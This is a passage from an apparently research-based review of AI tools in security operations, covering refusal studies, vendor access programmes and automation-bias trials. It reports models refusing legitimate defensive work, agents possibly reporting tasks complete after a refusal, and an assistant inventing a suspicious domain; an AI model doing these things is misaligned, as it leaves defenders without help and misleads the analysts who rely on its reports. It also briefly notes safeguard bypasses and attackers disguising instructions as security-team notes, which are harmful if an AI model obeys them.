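*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US event in which students defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2 per cent of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent, GPT-4o 10.2 per cent and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6 per cent.

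The models refused most often when students asked for help with system hardening, which means changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack. They refused 43.8 per cent of requests about hardening, 34.3 per cent about malware analysis, 22.7 per cent about vulnerability assessment and 18.9 per cent about incident response. They refused none about log analysis, but a program put each request in the first category whose keywords it matched, and it checked log analysis last, so a request to search logs for malware would count as malware analysis.

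The best-known result is that the models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as other requests (30.5 against 11.2 per cent). Campbell and colleagues call the two groups "semantically equivalent", but they don't describe matching the requests by meaning. They sorted requests by whether any of 11 words appeared, so the groups may also have differed in what the students wanted. The published rates imply that only about 120 requests contained any of the words, and that roughly 250 of the 291 refusals were for requests that contained none.

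The researchers could predict refusals little better than chance from the listed words and any claims of authorisation. A numerical representation of each request's whole meaning predicted them much better. The researchers conclude that models refuse requests that resemble harmful ones in meaning, whoever sends them.

Students who said they were authorised, for example by mentioning the blue team, were refused more often (21.8 per cent, compared with 11.6 per cent for the rest). When the researchers rewrote the refused requests to remove the claim, the rate for that group fell to 13.7 per cent. This suggests that the claim caused some refusals, perhaps because attackers often make the same claim to get around safeguards. But the paper doesn't mention sending the refused requests again unchanged as a control, and a model may answer on a second try anyway. The highest rate in the study, 50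 per cent for requests with both a listed word and a claim of authorisation, appears to come from about ten requests.

The true refusal rates are probably lower than the published ones. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained certain phrases, including "potentially malicious", which could easily appear in a helpful answer about malware. On a sample of 200 answers, the program found refusals in 50 per cent and human readers in 35 per cent. The researchers also treated every request as legitimate because it came from the competition. One example is a request for a tool that tries default passwords across a network, which a cautious model might reasonably refuse to write for a stranger.

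### Why agents suffer more

A person can reword a refused question or do the work by hand. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 suggested rewording when it flagged a request. Campbell and colleagues argue that an agent lacks these options and may report a task as complete after a refusal, leaving the system exposed. The agent's standing instructions may also describe it as an authorised security agent, and statements of this kind were associated with more refusals in the competition.

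The study tested only single requests, so this is a prediction. A developer can program an agent to try another model or call an analyst if a request is refused. But agents make many requests. If each step of an investigation had a 12.2 per cent chance of refusal, independently of the others, a ten-step investigation would have about a 73 per cent chance of at least one refusal.

### What Hugging Face lost

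The Hugging Face intrusion is better evidence about current models. A language model that sorted the company's alerts helped detect the intrusion, and the team then wanted agents to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events. Fortune (2026) reports that the company first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work". OpenAI has since said that several of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, drove the intrusion.

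Competition students had no trouble with log analysis, but Hugging Face submitted large volumes of real attack material. With GLM-5.2, its team finished in hours work that it says usually takes days. The team doesn't report how much time it lost to the refusals, but a team without the skills or hardware to run its own model would presumably have lost more.

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many other defenders have also run into high refusal rates across the leading models, though it gives no figure for incident response. Campbell and colleagues planned to compare each student team's refusal rate with its competition score, which would have measured the harm from refusals more directly, but their paper reports no result.

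### The case for refusing

A model can't identify the sender of a request from its text. If it accepted every claim of authorisation, attackers would claim to be authorised, just as intruders in Pandey and Bhujang's tests hid attacks behind notes that appeared to come from the security team.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the company blocks some requests it knows are probably harmless. Its classifiers have a "safety margin", so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. A wider margin catches more attackers but also blocks more defenders. Anthropic made the margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts.

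The margin is not supposed to cover incident response. Anthropic classes log analysis, incident response and malware reverse engineering as benign in its list of intended behaviour, and says any blocks of this work are likely to be false positives. By this standard, the refusals at Hugging Face were mistakes.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, drew the broader conclusion from the case that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble (Fortune, 2026). His argument is strong for tasks such as reading logs, where a freely available model can do the same work and a refusal does little to hinder attackers. It is weaker where the hosted model can do something that no freely available model can. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

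### Verified access

OpenAI and Anthropic now verify a defender's identity outside the conversation and then relax the safeguards on that customer's account. OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. By May, approved users got fewer refusals for malware analysis and for writing detection rules, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The safeguards still blocked requests for help stealing credentials or breaking into other people's systems.

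In August, OpenAI divided access into two tiers. Daybreak Blue, which it recommends to most defenders, removes the separate screening from GPT-5.6 Sol and covers incident response. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5 per cent of a set of advanced requests under normal safeguards and 2.0 per cent under Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber answered 95.0 per cent.

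The test used requests such as developing chains of exploits, which most incident responders don't need, so those figures don't show that Blue is almost useless to them. OpenAI gives no equivalent figures for reading malware or attack logs, so the benefit of Blue to a SOC is still unmeasured.

The page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers. The lowest, Defense Access, covers incident response and malware analysis. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for it within two days, which is too slow for a team already under attack, so a SOC has to apply in advance. On some account types, an administrator must also turn on access after approval. A firm that responds to incidents for clients needs a separate approval, which takes about a week.

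Anthropic warns that some permitted work may still be blocked after approval, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will stop accepting long-lived API keys, which many tools use. This makes stolen keys less useful, but a SOC that forgets to update its tools could lose access.

Anthropic is also trying to help defenders without giving them direct access to its strongest models. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a finished result, such as a patch or an alert. This makes misuse harder, but it also means an analyst can't ask the model an unusual question.

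### Weaker help instead of none

When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and users were notified. Anthropic says this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but the figure covers all users and several subjects, including biology. The share is probably much higher for a security team.

A weaker answer is usually better than none, but the switch means that, in the cases that look most like attacks, a SOC that has tested its agent on Fable 5 may get answers from a model it has never tested. The tool should therefore record which model gave each answer. The older model may also refuse, as Hugging Face found with Opus.

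### Dependence on the provider

A model that never refuses a request can still become unavailable. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic suspended both for every customer. The US government had imposed export controls, effective immediately, that barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. General access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, so a SOC that depended on it would have gone almost three weeks without it.

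The government had acted after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic responded with a new classifier, which blocks that technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 therefore behaved differently in July than in June under the same name.

Technical faults can also change a model's behaviour. Anthropic reported that three infrastructure faults had degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025, and that one of them affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. A gradual loss of quality is harder to notice than a complete failure. A SOC can check for it by running the same old alerts through its tool every day and comparing the verdicts.

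An ordinary outage may last longer than an attack. In June 2025, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API had errors for more than ten hours. Responders also lose access to any model hosted elsewhere if they disconnect the company from the internet to stop data theft.

A SOC is most likely to reach its usage limits during a large attack. AIDA, the system built by Tsegai and colleagues, cost 11 cents per alert, so a SOC with 100 alerts a day would spend about $330 a month on it. If the SOC capped spending at $500, an attack that set off 5,000 alerts would use up the budget before the tool had analyzed them all. Subscription plans can have tighter limits. In October 2026, Anthropic's Max plan let customers use at most half of their weekly allowance on Mythos 5.1 and Fable combined, after which they had to buy credits or switch models.

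### What a fallback needs

Hugging Face advises teams to prepare for incidents by choosing and vetting a capable model that they can run on their own servers. SANS also considers a local model the better choice in some cases. A local model keeps working if a provider withdraws its service, and it keeps the evidence in-house. But it can still refuse requests, as Llama did in the student competition, and it may be much less accurate.

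A team therefore has to test the spare model on its own past incidents, including malware and attack logs, because the model is unlikely to refuse routine alerts. The server running the model also needs protection from the rest of the network. The intruder at Hugging Face reached several internal clusters of machines, and a spare model on one of those would have been little use.

The tool needs a fixed rule, outside the model, for what to do when the model doesn't answer. After a refusal, a timeout or an exhausted budget, the tool should leave the alert open and notify an analyst. Otherwise it might treat a missing answer as a finding that the alert is harmless, much as some agents do when a search returns no results.

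If every model fails, analysts need their own logins to the SIEM and the endpoint software, along with saved searches and playbooks that work without AI. In the Manchester clerk's case, an analyst could check which device signed in from Singapore and disable the account by hand within minutes, but a full queue is harder to handle. A thorough investigation takes 75 minutes according to Kohgadai's survey, so one analyst can finish about six alerts in an eight-hour shift, and 100 alerts a day would take about 16 analysts. Few teams can keep that many in reserve, so they have to decide in advance which alerts people will investigate first.

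## Do human analysts catch the model's mistakes?

Analysts often miss an attack when a model tells them it is harmless. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 security analysts sorted suspicious emails, some with help from Microsoft's AI agent. When the agent called a malicious email harmless, 46 per cent of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17 per cent of those who worked without the agent.

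Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists first studied it in aviation and process control, where people supervise automated equipment. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), people in such settings overlooked problems that the system failed to flag and acted on its wrong advice. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring, gives the standard names for these mistakes: omission errors and commission errors. An analyst makes an omission error if she ignores the Manchester clerk's Singapore login because the agent closed the alert, and a commission error if she disables the clerk's account because the agent wrongly reported a theft.

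### Microsoft's trial

Many companies ask staff to report suspicious emails, and Microsoft says that in most organisations more than 90 per cent of the reported emails are harmless.

Bono, who works for Microsoft, took 93 emails that the company's employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The analysts came from outside the company. They could examine screenshots, the text of each email, its links and its attachments, and then had to call it malicious or harmless. Those who finished in good faith earned between $35 and $85, depending on their speed and accuracy. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

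- The Control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order and worked without AI.
- The Aware group (56 analysts) saw the agent's verdict on each email and a short explanation, and the emails it had called malicious came first.
- The Blind group (59 analysts) saw the emails in the same kind of order as the Aware group but did not know that an agent had sorted them.

The agent had labelled all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted mistakes. To create a miss, Bono relabelled a malicious email as harmless and attached a plausible explanation. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the explanation written for a genuine one. Each analyst's queue of 25 emails contained one planted miss and one planted false alarm. The agent's verdicts on the other 23 (four malicious and 19 harmless) were correct.

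The table gives the percentage of emails that analysts called malicious.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88 | 82 |
| Malicious | Harmless (planted) | 54 | 83 |
| Harmless | Harmless | 14 | 35 |
| Harmless | Malicious (planted) | 54 | 48 |

The agent's "harmless" verdicts strongly influenced analysts, whether the verdicts were right or wrong. Correct verdicts cut the analysts' false-alarm rate from 35 to 14 per cent, but wrong ones reduced the share of attacks they caught from 83 to 54 per cent. This 29-point drop is an imprecise estimate because each analyst saw only one attack with a planted "harmless" verdict. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 46 points.

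Bono found no sign that analysts accepted the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking them. The Aware group spent 53 per cent longer on malicious emails than the Control group did, and it was not significantly more likely to accept a planted false alarm. The trial could have missed a moderate effect, because the margin of error on that comparison is about 19 percentage points either way. Analysts accepted 54 per cent of the planted false alarms, even if they would have got nearly as many wrong without the agent. When a tool asks a person to approve each containment action, an analyst who examines the evidence carefully may still approve the wrong action if a harmless event looks suspicious.

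### Where the productivity gain comes from

The trial's best-known result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. Bono calculated this figure by counting only the emails the agent had flagged, as if it had closed the rest, although the Aware group read all 25 emails. The calculation also uses the agent's perfect record on the original 93 emails. If the agent instead finds 80 per cent of malicious emails, 80 per cent of its "malicious" verdicts are right, and a fifth of all emails are malicious, the gain falls to 3.1 times.

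Bono used the Blind group's answers to estimate that 83 per cent of the gain came from not having to read the emails the agent had cleared, and the other 17 per cent from the verdicts and explanations.

Analysts in the Control group found 79 per cent of the malicious emails. Those with a perfect agent found 88 per cent, and those with an agent that misses a fifth of malicious emails found 70 per cent. After an adjustment for the analysts' experience, the imperfect agent's group was 4 points below the Control group, a difference that was not statistically significant, and Bono concludes that the productivity gain comes with no loss of protection. That conclusion is too strong, because Bono had suggested 3 points as an acceptable difference and the trial was too small to rule out a loss well above that.

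The paper also mislabels its reading times as seconds. That would mean the Control group spent 1.9 seconds on a malicious email and 2.4 on a harmless one, but 56.9 on the "full corpus". The numbers make sense as minutes, since five malicious emails at 1.9 minutes and 20 harmless ones at 2.4 come to 57.5 minutes, about the length of a whole session. The mistake doesn't affect comparisons between the groups, but a SOC that used the printed units to plan staffing would underestimate reading time by a factor of 60.

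### Bias or a reasonable bet?

Some of the analysts' deference may have been sensible. Bono told the Aware group that about 95 per cent of the agent's "harmless" verdicts were correct. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless email. If p is the probability that an email is malicious, calling it malicious earned more points on average only when

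4p > 1 − p, or p > 20 per cent

An analyst who knew only that the agent had cleared an email would estimate about a 5 per cent chance that it was malicious, and would do best to agree with the agent. Disagreeing made sense only if the email itself looked suspicious enough to raise that chance above 20 per cent, and looking for such signs took time, which also affected pay. In a real SOC, missing an attack might do far more than four times as much harm as a false alarm, and analysts might then check more carefully.

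The order of the emails may also have contributed. The Aware group always saw the planted miss between the sixth and twenty-fifth emails, among 19 harmless ones, while the Control group could see it at any point. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group but without the verdicts, so its results would show how much the order mattered. The paper leaves that group out of this comparison.

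The planted misses were probably easier to catch than real ones. The agent had originally classified these emails as malicious, so they presumably contained clear signs of phishing. An email that the agent misclassifies on its own may also fool people, even those who never see the agent's verdict.

### A thousand reported emails

Suppose staff report 1,000 emails to a SOC and 11.88 per cent of them are malicious, the share in Microsoft's live operations. About 119 emails are then malicious, and an agent that finds 80 per cent of them misses about 24. If 80 per cent of the agent's "malicious" verdicts are right, it clears about 881 emails, made up of the 24 it missed and 857 harmless ones.

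The table compares three ways to handle the 881 cleared emails, using the error rates from the trial and reading its times as minutes.

| | No review | Review with the verdict visible | Review at the Control group's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks caught | 0 | 13 | 20 |
| Missed attacks remaining | 24 | 11 | 4 |
| Harmless emails called malicious | 0 | 120 | 300 |
| Hours of work | 0 | 26 | 35 |

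This is only an illustration, because it relies on synthetic errors and nobody has shown that analysts would maintain the same rates over 881 emails.

Bono recommends the first option, arguing that analysts tend to agree with the agent's "harmless" verdicts, so reviewing them takes time and adds little protection. Microsoft's product already closes these emails without review, so the company has an interest in this conclusion and in evidence that human review adds little.

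The trial's results only partly support the recommendation. Even with the verdict visible, analysts would catch more than half of the missed attacks, spending about two hours reading for each one caught. At £50 an hour, that would be £100 per attack, plus the cost of dealing with false alarms. A company might consider that worth paying to avoid losses such as a forged invoice.

The recommendation makes more sense for a better agent. An agent that found 95 per cent of malicious emails would miss only about six of the 119, and a visible review would still take roughly 26 hours but catch only about three of those. Newer agents may well be that good. But Microsoft has since extended the agent to identity and cloud alerts, which the trial didn't cover, and missing a stolen administrator account could do much more damage than missing one phishing email.

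### Hiding the verdict

Bono compares reviewing everything the agent clears with reviewing none of it. A SOC could instead have analysts review a random sample without seeing the agent's verdicts. The sample would have to include some emails the agent had flagged, because otherwise analysts could work out that it had cleared them all.

In the example above, a random sample of 100 cleared emails would contain about three missed attacks, and analysts working at the Control group's rates would catch about two. They would need four hours and would also flag about 34 harmless emails as malicious, so someone more experienced would have to check their answers.

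A sample this small is mainly useful for measuring how often the agent is wrong, since it leaves most of the 24 missed attacks undetected. After ten such samples, the analysts would have found about 22 missed attacks. If the agent's recall then fell from 80 to 60 per cent, perhaps because attackers had changed their methods, the next ten samples would reveal about 43, and the SOC would know that something had gone wrong. The team can also use each attack it finds to search the rest of the mail.

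Some evidence from other fields suggests that hiding the AI's verdict helps. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several ways of helping people check facts in cases where the AI was not very confident. When people saw the evidence the AI had found but not its verdict, their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent in cases the AI had judged correctly. In cases it had judged wrongly, they scored 64.0 per cent, compared with 61.5 per cent without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some other kinds of help did more good when the AI was right but more harm when it was wrong, so they did not improve accuracy overall.

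A SOC could copy this by having the agent collect the login records for the clerk's account and leave the verdict to the analyst. The analyst would still need to run their own searches. Otherwise an empty search result could mislead them, as one misled the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested.

Another option is to show analysts the model's verdict only after they have recorded their own. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this reduced over-reliance, but it doesn't remove the problem. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI support and in 67 switched to advice that contradicted their initial estimate. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38, so these experts would have done slightly better to ignore the advice. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it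 made the resulting errors larger. A SOC that used this method would do well to keep both answers and send disagreements to a second person.

### Studies without planted mistakes

Other experiments with security tasks report that AI help improves accuracy, but they tell us less about whether people notice bad advice.

The largest of these studies is the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), which tested an investigation agent made by Dropzone AI. The alliance randomly assigned 148 people with varying experience of SOC work to investigate two alerts either with the agent or by hand. One alert was about access to cloud storage and the other was about failed logins. According to the alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), 97 per cent of those with the agent reached the right conclusion on the storage alert, compared with 68 per cent of those without it. On the login alert, the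 figures were 85 and 63 per cent. People with the agent were also 45 per cent faster on the storage alert and 61 per cent faster on the login alert. Investigations became less thorough between the first alert and the second, by 29 per cent in the manual group and 16 per cent in the group with the agent, which the alliance attributes to fatigue.

Published accounts of the results disagree. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives the manual group's accuracy as 86 and 81 per cent, which would reduce the gains from 29 and 22 points to 11 and 4. The alliance's claim of "22–29%" matches its own figures, but its press release swaps the two alerts' gains. According to the release, Dropzone, a corporate member of the alliance, supported the project but had no influence over its content (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025).

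Nothing in the alliance's account suggests that the study deliberately exposed anyone to wrong advice from the agent. The study covered escalated alerts, for which a person has to confirm a malicious finding, so it also did not test the error that caused the trouble in Microsoft's trial, in which the agent labels an attack harmless. The two groups reported similar confidence, 3.6 to 3.7 on a four-point scale. This can't show whether people relied too much on the agent, because somebody who accepts a wrong verdict may feel as sure as somebody who has checked a correct one. Virtualization Review nevertheless takes the similar scores as a sign that people did not rely on it too much.

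Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, studied who benefits from a model's help. They gave six security tasks to 21 master's students in two focus groups. Eleven worked unaided and ten could use any language model. The students with a model did better on most of the easy and medium tasks. For example, 88 per cent of them gave the right answer about one legitimate email, compared with 18 per cent of the unaided students. The students with a model did less well on a hard question about defence strategies, where several chose plausible but wrong answers.

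Pekaric and colleagues also used a questionnaire to measure resilience, meaning how well a person recovers from stress. Resilience was strongly correlated with accuracy among students who had a model (r = 0.86), but the correlation was weaker and not significant among those without one (r = 0.49). The researchers suggest that models help resilient people most and may leave others more prone to automation bias.

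That would be useful to know when assigning people to review an agent's work, but the evidence is too weak to justify a SOC choosing its reviewers by questionnaire. With groups this small, the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance. The resilience scores of the students with a model also hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.88 on a scale from 6 to 30, so a few people could account for most of the correlation. And since the researchers did not plant any wrong advice, they could not measure how often less resilient students accepted it.

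*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied 58 people, none of them professional analysts. They classified phishing emails or samples of network traffic, first alone and then with a model, although some of the email group used the model first. The models were sometimes wrong, and in 8 cases participants gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one. In 28 cases, they corrected a wrong answer after the model gave them the right one, and in 14 they kept a wrong answer although the model was right.

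The advice therefore helped more often than it hurt. But the models gave wrong answers only 9 per cent of the time on emails and 13 per cent on network traffic, so eight cases may be a large share of the times people could have been misled. In the email task, people were more likely to follow the model when it sounded certain, even when it was wrong.

### Explanations, experience and second reviewers

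An explanation can make wrong advice more convincing, and every planted miss in Microsoft's trial came with one. Research cited in *Trusting the Tool* suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task from scratch. If so, a link to the log entry showing which device signed in from Singapore should help an analyst more than a paragraph about why the login seems normal.

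*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) tested four kinds of explanation on 12 security analysts and 12 students. Participants sorted alerts correctly 65 per cent of the time with only a confidence display, 71 per cent with a short written explanation, 78 per cent when the tool showed what would have changed its verdict, and 82 per cent with a confidence bar and an optional explanation. Novices sometimes accepted the written explanations uncritically. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells such tools, and calls the findings preliminary. The study doesn't report separate results for wrong recommendations, so participants may have scored higher by catching more of the tool's mistakes or by following more of its good advice.

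Experience offers some protection, at least in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. In Microsoft's trial, however, analysts with less than a year's experience found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than other analysts did. Bono thinks this is because junior analysts do more of this work every day. If so, recent practice may matter more than seniority when a SOC chooses its reviewers.

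Reviewing a finished draft is also difficult. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether those were false statements or omissions. An analyst who approves an incident summary faces a similar task, and the summaries that Pandey and Bhujang corrupted were misleading mostly because of what they omitted.

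Many security teams would respond by adding a second reviewer. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners, who rated over-reliance as the greatest risk of using language models. Some of them described a rule requiring a second reviewer. But in flight-simulator research summarised in *Check the box!*, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. People did better when they were responsible for the accuracy of their decisions, or when researchers had warned them about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system's output. A second analyst who sees the same verdict and explanation may agree with both the agent and the first analyst, so the second review should also start without the verdict.

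## How do the tools fare in the daily work of security teams?

Six analysts at a university security operations centre used a language-model assistant on 108 real alerts in 2026. They reused at least part of its report for 91 per cent of the alerts but kept its verdict for only 67 per cent. They said it saved them time, but nobody timed the same work without it.

### Incident summaries at Google

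An investigation usually ends with a short written summary, which managers, auditors and lawyers may later rely on. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could write it. The test used 50 closed incidents from Google's records for 2022 and 2023, including malware infections, phishing and break-ins to cloud servers. Gemini 1.5 Flash read the notes on each case and wrote a summary of two or three sentences. Eighteen Google analysts took part, 12 of whom had more than ten years' experience.

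Fifteen reviewers compared a language model's incident summaries with those their colleagues had written at the time. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61 per cent). They said the model had left out important details in 35 per cent of comparisons and got facts wrong in 42 per cent. One summary implied that Google had stopped some malware before it ran, although its first stage did run. Another said that a project's owner was working to improve security, which was not in the notes.

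Analysts found factual errors in only 4 per cent of the human summaries, but in 41 per cent of comparisons they said the model had included useful details that the human had omitted. Some of the model's own omissions may have occurred because it was instructed to be brief and avoid technical words. The model dates from 2024, so newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

Analysts then wrote 142 new summaries, 75 by editing the model's draft and 67 from scratch. They corrected at least one factual error in 59 per cent of the drafts. Editing took 250 seconds on average and writing from scratch took 310, a difference that could be due to chance. Both times include reading up on the case, which an analyst who had just handled it wouldn't need to do. The analysts found editing easier than writing from scratch for 48 per cent of the drafts and harder for 17 per cent.

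Two other analysts compared the edited summaries with the originals and preferred the edited ones 77 per cent of the time. This is the study's most favourable result, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the model. Colleagues had written the originals during ordinary shifts, whereas the participants had a list of what a good summary contains and no incident to deal with. The paper doesn't report a comparison with the 67 summaries written from a blank page, which would have been fairer. The result also doesn't show how many of the model's errors remained after editing.

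Several participants disliked having to check every fact in a draft. Kramer and colleagues warn that tired analysts may let errors through and suggest that other analysts regularly review a sample of the summaries. One participant said that writing the summary made them step back from the details and check that the investigation had answered all its original questions. This participant saw a risk that analysts who only edit a draft would skip that check.

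### An assistant built inside a SOC

Google's analysts were working on old cases, whereas Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, followed an assistant in live use. Two doctoral students worked as junior analysts in the SOC of a large university for about 14 months. They found that analysts spent much of each shift copying addresses and names from one system to another, and only a small part deciding whether alerts were real.

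The students built an assistant, the SOC AI Companion, to do the copying. When an analyst gives it a ticket (the case file for an alert), it searches the logs, looks up the addresses involved, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommendation. It runs on a machine inside the SOC and mostly uses GLM-4.7-Flash, a fairly small open-weight model. It can only read records, so a bad investigation wastes time but can't lock an account or disconnect a computer.

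In the spring of 2026, the SOC's managers let experienced analysts use the Companion. At first, it handled just three tickets in more than four weeks, partly because it reported its lookups only as text. Analysts were used to attaching screenshots to their reports as proof, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The students then changed the software to capture an image of the page behind each lookup. The model writes the text but can't alter the images, so an analyst can see at a glance that a result is real.

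Use rose quickly after that. In the last four weeks the researchers tracked, analysts ran 48 per cent of the SOC's tickets through the Companion. The screenshots probably helped, but analysts were also getting used to the tool, and the students kept improving it. A screenshot proves only that a lookup returned a certain result, not that the Companion looked in the right place.

Analysts could rewrite the Companion's standing instructions to suit their habits. When they did, they kept a median of 98 per cent of the draft's wording in the final report, compared with 70 per cent under the original instructions. Keener users may have been more likely to write their own instructions, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference. Most security teams have less say over their tools. In ISSA's *Life and Times of The Cybersecurity Professional VIII* (2026), a survey of 380 members of a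 professional association, 71 per cent said their organisations make technology decisions without involving the security team.

### What analysts kept and what they changed

Banstola and colleagues studied 108 tickets from late April to the end of July. Three of the six analysts handled 100 of them. The median overlap between the Companion's draft and the analyst's final report was 96.7 per cent, though a report written from scratch still scores about 50 per cent because it contains the same addresses and names. Analysts filed the draft text essentially unchanged on 35 tickets, used part of it on 63 and ignored it on 10.

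They were less willing to accept its judgement. On 34 tickets, they deleted its recommended action and filed a report that called for none, often keeping the rest of the draft. The paper's counts imply the following breakdown of verdicts.

| Companion's verdict | Tickets | Analyst said benign | Analyst said uncertain | Analyst said malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 26 | 12 | 2 |
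| Malicious | 30 | 7 | 1 | 22 |

In most of the differences, the Companion rated a ticket uncertain and the analyst reached a definite verdict. Analysts closed 26 of the uncertain tickets as benign, and 15 of those came from the same rule, which flags a Cloudflare service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet. Attackers use this service, but so do students with hobby projects. The analysts knew how common student use was on their network, but the Companion had no tool for checking this.

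The Companion and the analyst disagreed outright in seven cases, and each time the Companion classified the activity as malicious while the analyst judged it benign. In one of these cases, the Companion was clearly wrong. The alert included a link to information about a piece of malware as background to the rule, and the Companion reported that the malware was on the user's computer.

The other six were matters of judgement. Five depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when its traffic matches a known attack pattern. In four of those, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, so the Companion may have been right that someone attempted an attack, and the analyst may also have been right that no response was needed.

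On another ticket, the Companion named as suspicious a web domain that the model had made up. The domain appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result, but it fitted the pattern described in the alert, so nothing in the draft revealed the error. The analyst discovered it only by asking where the domain had come from. The researchers compared the drafts with the Companion's records and found no other invented evidence in the 108 tickets, which is a good result for a small model.

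Banstola and colleagues think these corrections ease the worry that analysts trust AI too much. The corrections do show that the analysts were reading the drafts. But in all seven outright disagreements, the analyst thought the Companion had overstated the threat. When it labeled an alert benign, the analysts agreed all 38 times. Those labels may all have been right, but nobody reinvestigated the alerts to check, and analysts in Microsoft's trial often failed to notice when an attack had been wrongly cleared.

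### What practitioners say on Reddit

A study of one SOC can't show what is usual elsewhere. In *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026) took a wider view by analysing 892 posts from three cybersecurity forums on Reddit, dated December 2022 to September 2025.

Of the 325 posts that described a use for language models, 43 per cent concerned triage and incident response. Most often, analysts gave the model logs or a timeline, asked what might have happened, and made the decision themselves. Some teams let a model make the first assessment of an alert, with a person approving any action. Only five posts described handing whole classes of routine work to a model that acted with little or no human involvement. In one, a self-described security chief said the system isolated computers and disabled accounts by itself.

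People also talked about ambitious uses more than they adopted them. Of the posts about tools already in use, 28 per cent were about writing scripts and search queries, 26 per cent were about reports, and 18 per cent were about triage and incident response. Using the tools to write scripts may appeal partly because an analyst can test a script before relying on it.

Posters were mostly positive about speed (54 posts to 10) and overwhelmingly negative about reliability (55 to 3). In ten posts, people complained about the time spent checking or correcting the output. One of them said a team put nearly four times as much effort into correcting its new tool as into handling incidents. By contrast, a poster who claimed to be a senior analyst said a model had cut average triage time from about 45 minutes to under two.

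Nobody can verify either claim, or that the posters do the jobs they describe. People who post about AI probably have stronger opinions about it than those who don't, and Reddit users may adopt new technology earlier than their colleagues. Nearly all the posts (863 of 892) came from one forum. The researchers also counted posts rather than organisations, so we can't work out from five posts about autonomous response how many companies use it. In Kohgadai's later survey, 43 per cent of respondents let AI carry out at least some actions alone. The posts are more useful for identifying the problems people run into than for estimating how common those problems are.

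### Does checking cancel the time saved?

A simple calculation shows when a drafting tool saves time. Let m be the time an analyst needs to handle an alert by hand, c the time needed to read and check the model's draft, and r the share of drafts that the analyst rejects and redoes. The tool saves time on average when

c + r × m < m, or c < (1 − r) × m

At the university SOC, about a quarter of the final reports differed substantially from the draft. If an analyst redid all of those by hand and a typical alert took 15 minutes, the Companion would save time as long as checking a draft took less than about 11 minutes. If analysts rejected two-thirds of a tool's drafts, checking each draft would have to take less than five minutes.

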